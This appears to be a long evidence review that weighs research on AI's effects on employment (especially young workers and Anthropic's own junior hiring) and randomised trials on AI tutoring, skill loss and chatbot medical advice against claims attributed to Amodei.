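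Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) argued that public collections of chats lean towards casual use. The Observatory's collection is also small, and part of it is dated, because coding tools have greatly changed how people use Claude since 2025. It may not represent most users, but outsiders can inspect it, which they can't do with Anthropic's huge, recent sample.

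As a partial remedy, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude use. The groups, listed in Anthropic's appendix to the announcement, are a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, which has also reviewed the company's risk reports. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed it. Anthropic used a similar arrangement for *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic study of 249,834 chats. Before sharing the data for that study, it removed fewer than 5% of the conversations for breaking its usage policies. The outside researchers can now ask questions that Anthropic might not have asked, but they still depend on it to draw the sample and run the classification.

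A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. *What Google's new AI study tells us* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Google report that uses 15 million conversations, but outsiders still have to trust Google's account of them.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations, drawn from a year of chats that 73,852 people in the United States shared with the researchers. Health was the most common of 28 subjects, at about one conversation in ten. The participants volunteered, so they may not be typical of ChatGPT users. But the result fits Amodei's remark that medical questions are among the most common casual uses of Claude, and it comes from a source her company doesn't control.

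## Jobs: employment data and reports from employers

Payroll records and government labour surveys can show whether employers hired, kept or dismissed people, which chat records cannot. But they seldom show which employers use AI, so researchers have to infer its effect by comparing different kinds of work.

Researchers usually rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or already does. They then compare how employment changed in the most and least exposed occupations after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An event that affects all occupations equally, such as a general recession, does not change the difference between the two groups.

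Other changes at about the same time affected some occupations more than others. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and began to cut staff. A change in US tax law also made software developers more expensive to employ from 2022 until Congress reversed most of it in 2025. Programmers are both highly exposed to AI and sensitive to all three changes, so anyone who made only the simple comparison would wrongly attribute some of the effects of these changes to AI.

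Comparing younger and older workers in the same occupation helps separate the effect of AI from that of high interest rates, which should reduce demand for programmers of every age. But it doesn't separate them completely, because when companies stop hiring for any reason, people looking for their first job suffer most.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most influential study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. Its sample covers the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The three Stanford economists first released the study in August 2025. The figures below come from their August 2026 revision, released three months after Amodei's talk.

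| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| Most exposed fifth of occupations, all ages | +4% |
| Aged 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

The first two rows support Amodei, since even the most exposed occupations employ more people than they did before ChatGPT. The last two rows give the study's main result. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there were about 89 in 2026. That is 19% below the 110 there would have been if their number had grown as fast as that of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

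Almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure is not a count of jobs that AI destroyed. But the gap is widening; by the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025.

The economists used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell mainly in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising. The distinction Amodei drew for the students between replacing and enabling work therefore seems to matter for jobs. She found the Index data reassuring, but the economists used it to identify where young people's employment fell.

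Critics suggested that interest rates were the real cause. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists replied that rates affect overall employment but poorly explain such a large fall in entry-level hiring. The revised study strengthens their argument, because the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms and all computer occupations, so over-hiring in Silicon Valley can't fully explain it.

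The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the level of education in each occupation. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a fall in demand for young graduates would look like an effect of AI whatever its cause. But AI may have caused that fall, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The economists also found that employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The study's sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees and excludes any founded after January 2021, some of which could be hiring the young people established companies turn away. The results hold when firms can enter and leave the sample, though ADP's clients may still not fully represent new businesses. The economists call their results descriptive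 and do not claim to measure AI's effect. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

### Studies that find little effect

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to government records. They compared people in 11 exposed occupations who had adopted chatbots with people who had not, and found no significant effect on pay or hours. Their estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. This is a more direct test than ranking whole occupations, but the data ended in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab (2025) studied the overall mix of US occupations and found nothing remarkable in how it had changed.

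Two months before the talk, Anthropic published a study by its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory that introduced a measure called observed exposure. Earlier measures mostly estimated what AI could do in theory. Massenkoff and McCrory counted a task only if AI could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people were already using Claude for it at work. They gave automated use full weight and collaborative use half weight, then averaged across a job's tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it. A clerk's job would score 50% if the clerk spent 40% of the week on tasks that companies automate with Claude, 20% on tasks that people do together with Claude, and the rest on tasks done without Claude.

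Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Across all computer and mathematical occupations, Claude covered 33% of tasks, compared with the 94% that AI could in theory speed up. The measure uses only Claude's records, so it misses work that people do with other companies' models.

Massenkoff and McCrory then compared unemployment in the most exposed quarter of the workforce with unemployment among workers who scored zero for exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT appeared. This is much better evidence than the Economic Index for Amodei's view that AI had not put many people out of work.

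Their method could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point in the exposed group, which is enough to rule out a slump for office workers on the scale of the 2007–2009 recession, when US unemployment doubled. But the exposed group is a quarter of the US workforce, or roughly 40 million people, so as many as 400,000 could have lost their jobs to AI without producing a clear result.

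The study also found that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to start a new job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though the result was only just statistically significant. Older workers saw no such fall. TechInformed reported that Anthropic had to correct the chart of this result because the labels for the two age groups were swapped.

In July McCrory reviewed 18 months of the company's research and wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", as Fortune (2026) reported. Unemployment was 4.2%. A month earlier Dario Amodei had argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Both may be right, since Dario Amodei was talking about the future rather than the current labor market. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), also published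 in June, accepts that entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations have already seen weaker employment growth.

### How jobs can disappear without layoffs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly because companies hired fewer of them, and much less because companies dismissed them or they left.

A hypothetical company employs 40 people aged 22 to 25. Each year it hires ten 22-year-olds, ten others turn 26, and nobody leaves. Then AI takes over some of the simpler work, and the company starts hiring only eight a year. The number of employees aged 22 to 25 falls to 38, then 36, 34 and, after four years, 32, a drop of 20%. All 40 of the original employees still have their jobs, so a manager could truthfully say that AI had replaced nobody.

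They may not appear in the unemployment figures either. The US survey that Massenkoff and McCrory used assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, and many new graduates have never had a job. Some go back to university or take other work. The growth in young people's employment in less exposed occupations suggests that many found work, though the payroll data can't show whether they had trained for it.

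Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession initially earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better times, and that the difference took about ten years to disappear. Recessions end, but if AI permanently reduces the need for junior staff, later graduates will face the same problem, and employers will eventually run short of experienced people.

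### Customer service

Customer service was the main exception Amodei named. Massenkoff and McCrory's ranking supports her choice, since only programmers scored higher. But a high score means companies use Claude for much of the work, which doesn't by itself mean they need fewer people.

The effect on employment depends on how much demand for customer service grows. If AI lets each agent handle 25% more calls, a call centre needs 20% fewer agents for the same number of calls. If faster, cheaper service also brings in 25% more calls, the centre needs as many agents as before.

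Employers' own announcements are an unreliable guide to AI's effect on jobs. Switzer, an Australian business site, reports that Commonwealth Bank tried to cut 45 call centre jobs in July 2025 because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The bank reversed the decision the following month and admitted it had been wrong to think it didn't need those jobs. In February 2026 the software company WiseTech announced about 2,000 job cuts over two years, including up to half the jobs in some teams, such as customer service. It called this a "deep AI transformation". That explanation sounds better to investors than saying a company hired too many people.

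Both cases suggest that some employers are trying to replace customer service staff, as Amodei said, but neither case can show how many jobs the whole industry has lost to AI.

### Software developers

Amodei guessed that software developers will remain but write less code, and they are already writing less. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), which drew on 53 interviews and a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, found that AI was "radically changing the nature of work" for developers. These employees had early access to the tools and a strong interest in them, so their experience is better evidence of where the work may be going than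 of where it is now.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes a similar distinction between coding and the rest of the job in its forecasts. It expects employment of computer programmers, who mainly write and test code, to fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034. It expects the much larger group of software developers, testers and quality analysts, many of whom also design systems and work out what users need, to grow by 15%. But as Anthropic points out, such forecasts have seldom been much more accurate than extending past trends. This forecast also largely predates the coding agents that have since changed the work.

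Employment trends so far differ by age. In the first version of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had continued to grow. The peak came at the end of the hiring boom, so the comparison starts from an unusually high point, but that applies to older developers too.

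Amodei's guess therefore fits experienced developers fairly well, but it is less helpful to the business leaders who ask her about their daughters' degrees. A daughter now at Stanford will be about 22 when she applies for a job, and the profession's survival won't help her much if companies mainly want experienced developers.

### Anthropic's own hiring

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that juniors make up a shrinking share of the company's technical hires. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the full report, starting in early 2025 that share fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Job advertisements for juniors dropped especially sharply after December 2025, so the shift was well under way when Amodei spoke at Stanford in May 2026.

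These figures are shares, and the company tripled in size over the same period. If its technical departments also tripled, then every 100 technical employees at the start, including 21 juniors, became 300 at the end, including 42 juniors. Anthropic may well employ twice as many junior technical staff as before. But it hired far fewer of them than it would have at its old proportions, which is a milder version of the pattern in the payroll data.

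AI is a plausible cause. By August, Anthropic's AI agents were logging six hours of work for every hour its employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, and that hiring managers had begun to emphasize judgment and independence over technical expertise. Co-founder Jack Clark gave the same reason in an interview described in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

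The six-to-one ratio is less dramatic than it sounds. In *The Agent Workforce Kit* (2026), Dominguez notes that an agent spends about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person to answer. Anthropic also became much richer and more famous during these months, so it could attract experienced engineers who might once have refused to join a small start-up. A company in that position might hire fewer juniors even without AI.

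The study relies on Anthropic's personnel records, logs of its agents, and interviews with 17 employees, none of which outsiders can check. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a Guardian report in which researchers questioned the company's motives, since it was about to sell shares and the study presents its product as a substitute for labour. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the productivity gains, but the fall in junior hiring is less obviously flattering to the company, particularly since its president had recently told students that AI mostly enables work.

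### What Anthropic's customers said

Anthropic's study *Working with AI*, published on November 23, gives the employers' side, based on 66 interviews Anthropic conducted at 58 US companies that use Claude. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose companies for variety, from AI start-ups to century-old manufacturers, and did not try to represent the whole economy.

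*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies it covered said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the companies that had reduced hiring expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third of the reductions came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% once an AI agent could check documents against its rules.

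This agrees closely with the payroll data, although Anthropic used a different method. Its obvious weakness is that the researchers spoke to people who still worked at these companies. A manager may prefer to describe a cut as slower hiring, and the people who could contradict that have left.

Some of the losses also fell on people the companies did not employ directly. Nine companies had reduced outsourcing, including software development, customer service and legal work, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). Faisal reports that contractors, especially those abroad, were affected first. A company that cancels a contract with a call centre in Manila reports no layoffs in the United States, even if the call centre then dismisses 50 people. If employers make their first cuts in poorer countries, Amodei's claim that AI seldom replaces workers and her hope that it will be an equaliser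 for those countries both look weaker.

The interviews also support the more optimistic part of her account. According to Huxiu, 55% of the AI uses with a clear benefit increased what the company produced, and 19% cut its costs. Companies were more often trying to do more work than to do the same work with fewer people. But only 7% of these uses directly benefited employees. One executive discovered that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them so they could spend it walking their dogs.

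Neely describes a company that decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. Junior analysts had learned what to doubt in the results by writing and defending such queries. Huxiu reports that law firms have begun having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together so that the juniors still develop judgment.

### When helping becomes replacing

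In September, Anthropic's economists and an outside co-author set out what would have to change for AI to replace workers on a large scale. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them. The fourth row of the table is a rough calculation from the first three. The unemployment figures for the last two scenarios come from *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026).

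| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Net share of work that people lose | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points above normal | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

The calculation is:

**net share of work lost = share done with AI × share automated × (1 − new tasks per automated task)**

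In the substantial scenario, this gives 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 7%. If we keep the use of AI at 12% but take the other two assumptions from the modest scenario, people lose 3% of the work, and if we take them from the extreme scenario, people lose almost 11%. The same use of AI can therefore displace more than three times as much human work, depending on whether people stay involved and whether new tasks appear for them.

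The economists took the modest scenario's 50% from chats with Claude and noted that the share on the API was closer to 75%. Amodei's description of AI as mostly an aid to workers fits the first figure much better than the second. New tasks are harder to predict. The economists cite an estimate that new tasks in the United States appeared about as fast as old ones disappeared between 1947 and 1987, but only half as fast over the following 30 years.

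Unemployment also depends on how easily people can change occupation. In the extreme scenario, moving between office work and other jobs is about four times harder than it is now. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of coders and call centre agents who might have to become electricians or nurses, which few could do within a year.

The model leaves out recessions, advances in robotics, and the chance that people who lose their jobs will spend less and so cause further job losses. Some of the economists who reviewed it doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. It also doesn't distinguish between office workers by age or experience. A slowdown that mainly affects 22-year-olds, like the one in the payroll records, wouldn't show up in its results until it was large enough to raise unemployment among office workers as a whole.

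## Experiments on learning, skill and medical advice

When companies hire fewer juniors, fewer people learn a trade by doing its simpler work. Amodei had a related worry about everyone who uses AI. In McDowell's transcript, she contrasts using AI in a way that "can make you smarter" with using it to "turn your brain off". Experiments can test whether people can do more without AI after using it as a patient tutor, and less after using it to avoid thinking.

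Interviews can't settle this. A student who pastes homework into a chatbot may never have cared about the subject, so indifference could explain a bad exam result just as well as the chatbot could. Teachers' choices cause a similar problem. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that every instructor is running an informal experiment with AI, but that how they use it depends on who they are, where they work and what they teach.

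Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the AI. If the groups are large enough, each has about the same mix of keen and indifferent students, and of people who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. Any later gap between the groups comes from either the AI or luck, and researchers can calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap that big. Students also have to take the final test without AI, or it measures the chatbot's ability along with theirs.

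### Answers or hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a 2025 paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known trial. About 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised maths with a plain version of GPT-4, with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, or with no AI. They all then took a test on their own. The table uses the percentages in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* and sets the no-AI group's result at 100.

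| | No AI | Plain chatbot | Hint-giving chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems solved correctly | 100 | 148 | 227 |
| Score on the later test without AI | 100 | 83 | About 100 |

Students did much better on practice work with either chatbot. But the plain chatbot left them worse prepared for the test than if they had never used it, which supports Amodei's warning. The hints in the other chatbot prevented this harm but did not raise test scores, so there is less support for her hope.

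The two chatbots also differed in accuracy. The researchers gave the hint-giving version the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, while the plain version got about half the problems wrong. Some students may have done badly because they had learned wrong methods from it. Current models seldom get school maths wrong, so that part of the harm has probably gone, but a more accurate chatbot is also more tempting to copy from.

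Students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, so people can misjudge how much they learn with AI.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Anthropic ran its own trial with adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

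The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check AI-written code. The AI users finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

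Researchers usually express such gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. On a test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations is about four points. The programmers' gap was 0.74 standard deviations, which puts the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the other group.

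Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the screens and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Manner of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
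| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking AI to find and fix faults | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These results fit Amodei's two versions but don't confirm them, because the programmers chose how to use the AI and the groups are tiny. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able. Even taken at face value, the figures support her warning more than her hope. The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, hardly better than the programmers who had no AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33%.

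The conditions also encouraged shortcuts, because the researchers asked everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, though many employers do the same. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about a quarter still did so after an explicit warning. To stop this, Shen and Tamkin switched to a different recruitment site and recorded screens.

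Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so we can't tell whether the gap would have lasted. Someone who kept using Trio at work might have caught up within a week. Shen and Tamkin suspect that AI agents, which need fewer instructions than a chat assistant, would leave people knowing even less.

### Three tutors, three results

Both of those trials were short. Three longer trials of AI tutors in ordinary classes, all reported in 2026, had mixed results.

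Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used Guided Learning, a setting in Google's Gemini that resembles Claude's learning mode, in about half of their maths lessons. The teacher set the aims and opening questions, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations.

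For *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed struggling students at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The schools gave some year groups Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches students and withholds answers. The other year groups had their usual extra maths lessons. Khanmigo users gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research.

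The third and most worrying result comes from *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, which studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The study randomly chose which of its 30 instructors got a GPT-4o tutor that drew on their course materials. Where sections of the same course could be compared, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the fall was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. The estimated loss for students who were the first in their family to attend university was more than twice that of other students.

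*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a fourth trial, with about 7,200 students. Instructors built whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students, such as practice tutors or characters to interview for a business case. Students' scores on exams taken without AI rose, which makes it hard to conclude that AI tutors work in schools but not at universities.

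The table converts each result into what it would mean for a student who would otherwise have come exactly in the middle.

| Trial | Effect in standard deviations | Middle student moves from the 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | +0.26 | 60th |
| Tennessee, per school year | +0.06 to +0.08 | 52nd or 53rd |
| Maryland, sections of the same course | −0.37 | 36th |
| 19 universities, one term | +0.26 to +0.32 | 60th to 63rd |

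These figures are imprecise. In both Sierra Leone and the 19 universities, the plausible range runs from almost no gain to half a standard deviation or more. Google also describes its result as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, which sounds very large for about 15 hours with a chatbot. That conversion implies that students in poorer countries normally gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year, so even a moderate improvement equals a long time at school.

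The Maryland figure may overstate the harm to learning, because grades can depend on coursework. Recorded participation, which includes submitted assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 standard deviations, and a student who understands the subject but skips assignments can still get a lower grade. Because there were only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could also have shifted the result.

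### Why the results differ

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the same pattern in two studies by one researcher, so differences between research teams don't explain it. AI maths practice seemed to help struggling middle schoolers, while an AI assistant hurt college students' grades.

How much students used the tutor explains a good deal of the results. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the AI classes reached the 12 hours that Google had asked for. In Tennessee, almost every student tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Some students asked for jokes or an essay on the history of pizza. Oreopoulos and Low could not separate the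 tutor's effect from the website's, but the tutor probably contributed little because students mostly ignored it. The small gain may still be worth the price of about $15 per student a year.

Younger children used AI even less when left to themselves. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports trials in which elementary school pupils had time set aside for an AI reading tutor. Nearly half of those working alone never opened it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Human helpers raised use by one to four minutes a week.

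Supervision probably also matters. The teachers in Sierra Leone decided what the AI was for in each lesson and checked afterwards what students had understood. Only 5% of conversations there were mainly attempts to get an answer. At Maryland, students used the tutor in their own time, and about 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Fewer than 1% asked for feedback on their own work. Asking for an explanation is often a good way to learn, so these requests don't prove that students were avoiding effort. However, few students used the tutor to test themselves.

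Students' motives may explain some of this. An undergraduate with a deadline wants to finish the assignment, and instructors in Li and colleagues' trial noticed that use rose as deadlines approached. A 13-year-old sharing a new device with a friend in class has little reason to hurry.

The effect also depends on what AI replaces. In the Sierra Leone trial, in Port Loko District, it took over some lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. At Maryland it seems to have displaced discussions, quizzes and assignments that were helping students. AI can also harm students when their teachers are the ones using it. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a trial in which students felt less motivated after their teachers got an AI assistant, and students of the weaker teachers scored lower in final exams.

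Amodei hoped AI would be an equaliser, and the Sierra Leone trial's results on this are mixed. The trial raised scores in one of the world's poorest countries, but stronger students gained more. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while a student who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06.

### Has anyone tested learning mode?

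No published randomised trial appears to have tested Claude's learning mode. The Sierra Leone trial tested Google's equivalent, with a lot of help from teachers. The nearest test of Claude itself is *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested several Claude models but used the researchers' own prompts.

In that study, 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, spent an hour with a human tutor on a video call, with an AI tutor, or watching videos about something else. On a new test taken without help, those with an AI tutor gained about six percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or one or two more correct answers out of 27. The average gain across 13 AI tutors was statistically equivalent to the gain from human tutors, though the study did not establish this for the verbal section alone. Expert tutors liked the lesson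 plans written by Anthropic's models best.

So AI can teach people something in an hour if they came to learn. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports a similar success among 194 physics students, who learned more from a specially built AI tutor than from a well-run group class. Given these results, learning mode can probably work for a willing student.

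Amodei said she wanted guardrails such that people could still switch their brains off, but would "have to really be trying to do it". Learning mode instead requires students to choose it over an ordinary Claude that will answer at once. The Tennessee trial suggests how many would make that choice. Khan Academy has since redesigned its website so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice, after finding that students did not go looking for help.

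The evidence is less clear on whether a good tutor should always hold back. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), some of the 334 university students had an AI tutor from the start of a study session, while others had to read alone first. Access to a tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations overall, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to wait. The students were paid for good exam results, which gave them a reason to use the tutor well.

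*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes a second Tennessee experiment, with more than 6,000 middle schoolers, in which some students had to master a topic before moving on. The most encouraging results a week later came from combining this rule with AI help, though they were only marginally significant. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues concluded that AI tutoring needs a structure that makes students work through their mistakes. A setting that students can leave at any time doesn't provide that structure.

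### Losing skills people already have

There is much less experimental evidence for cognitive atrophy, the loss of an ability one already had, than for failure to learn something new. Both Claude users and the American public fear such atrophy.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a widely publicized study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions as they wrote, and most could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. This fits Amodei's description of not engaging one's brain, but it doesn't show that their brains had lost any ability, since people can use their brains less during a task without losing the capacity to do it.

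The best evidence of a lost skill comes from an observational study in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier, but a drop of a fifth within months is large enough to take seriously. Amodei advises people to check Claude's medical answers with a professional, which relies on professionals keeping their skills.

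### Do patients who like their doctor do better?

Amodei's claim that patients who like their doctors have better outcomes is true if patients judge the outcome. Johanna Birkhäuer and colleagues (2017) pooled 47 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between trusting a health professional and having better outcomes. The correlation was 0.30 for outcomes that patients rated themselves, such as symptoms and quality of life, and about zero for objective measures.

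Correlations between health and the doctor-patient relationship can mislead, because patients who recover tend to think well of their doctor. John Kelley and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (2014) by pooling 13 randomised trials in which researchers had changed how clinicians dealt with patients. Better relationships improved health by a small amount, 0.11 standard deviations, which would move a patient from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

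The effect can be much larger for conditions where the main problem is how patients feel. Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues (2008) gave sham acupuncture to people with irritable bowel syndrome. After three weeks, 62% of those treated by a warm, attentive practitioner reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of those whose practitioner was businesslike and 28% of those on a waiting list. Because the treatment was fake and the practitioners had no diagnosis to improve, the difference can't be explained by Amodei's suggestion that warm doctors try harder to find out what is wrong.

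Nobody has measured anything like the fivefold rise in the importance of bedside manner that Amodei predicted. She assumes that warmth will remain a human speciality, but one study gives some reason to doubt this, at least in writing. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) had health professionals compare answers to 195 medical questions from a public internet forum without knowing who had written them. The evaluators rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were busy volunteers typing on a forum, so their answers were a weak standard for comparison, and a chatbot can't comfort a patient in person.

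### Asking a chatbot before a doctor

Amodei's rule was to ask Claude but confirm with a professional. The largest trial of the public using chatbots for medical advice is *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants were given a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

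When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who talked to the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better on either measure than people without a chatbot. Many chatbot users left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several the chatbot had made. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar words, chatbots advised one to go to hospital at once and the other to lie down in a dark room.

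The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024 and now several generations old. None was a Claude model, so the Oxford result shouldn't be taken as a measure of how today's Claude would perform. Models have improved quickly since then. On OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations that doctors helped to grade, GPT-4o scored 32% and o3, released less than a year later, scored 60%. But the models in the Oxford study could already identify most of the conditions, so newer models will help the public mainly if they are better at asking about missing symptoms and at making urgent possibilities impossible to overlook. That improvement is plausible, but only a new trial with ordinary people can confirm it.

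One family's experience can't show that Claude is better than doctors at complex cases, but a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) makes Amodei's experience less surprising. Fifty American doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could consult GPT-4 evidently didn't make good use of it, even though it was often right.

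A professional's check therefore doesn't guarantee that the better answer is used. In Goh's trial, however, someone had already examined the patient and written up the findings, which is the part Amodei said AI can't do. Doctors can also learn to work with such tools. At 15 clinics in Nairobi, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without a GPT-4o assistant that commented on their decisions as they worked. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI helped run the study.

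No trial has tested Amodei's whole procedure, in which a patient asks a chatbot first and then takes the answer to a doctor. Her rule protects patients well against taking the wrong pill or stopping one they need, but less well against false reassurance. Someone who gets advice from Claude to rest and wait has no treatment to ask a doctor about, and may never make the appointment. People in the Oxford trial, with or without a chatbot, tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.
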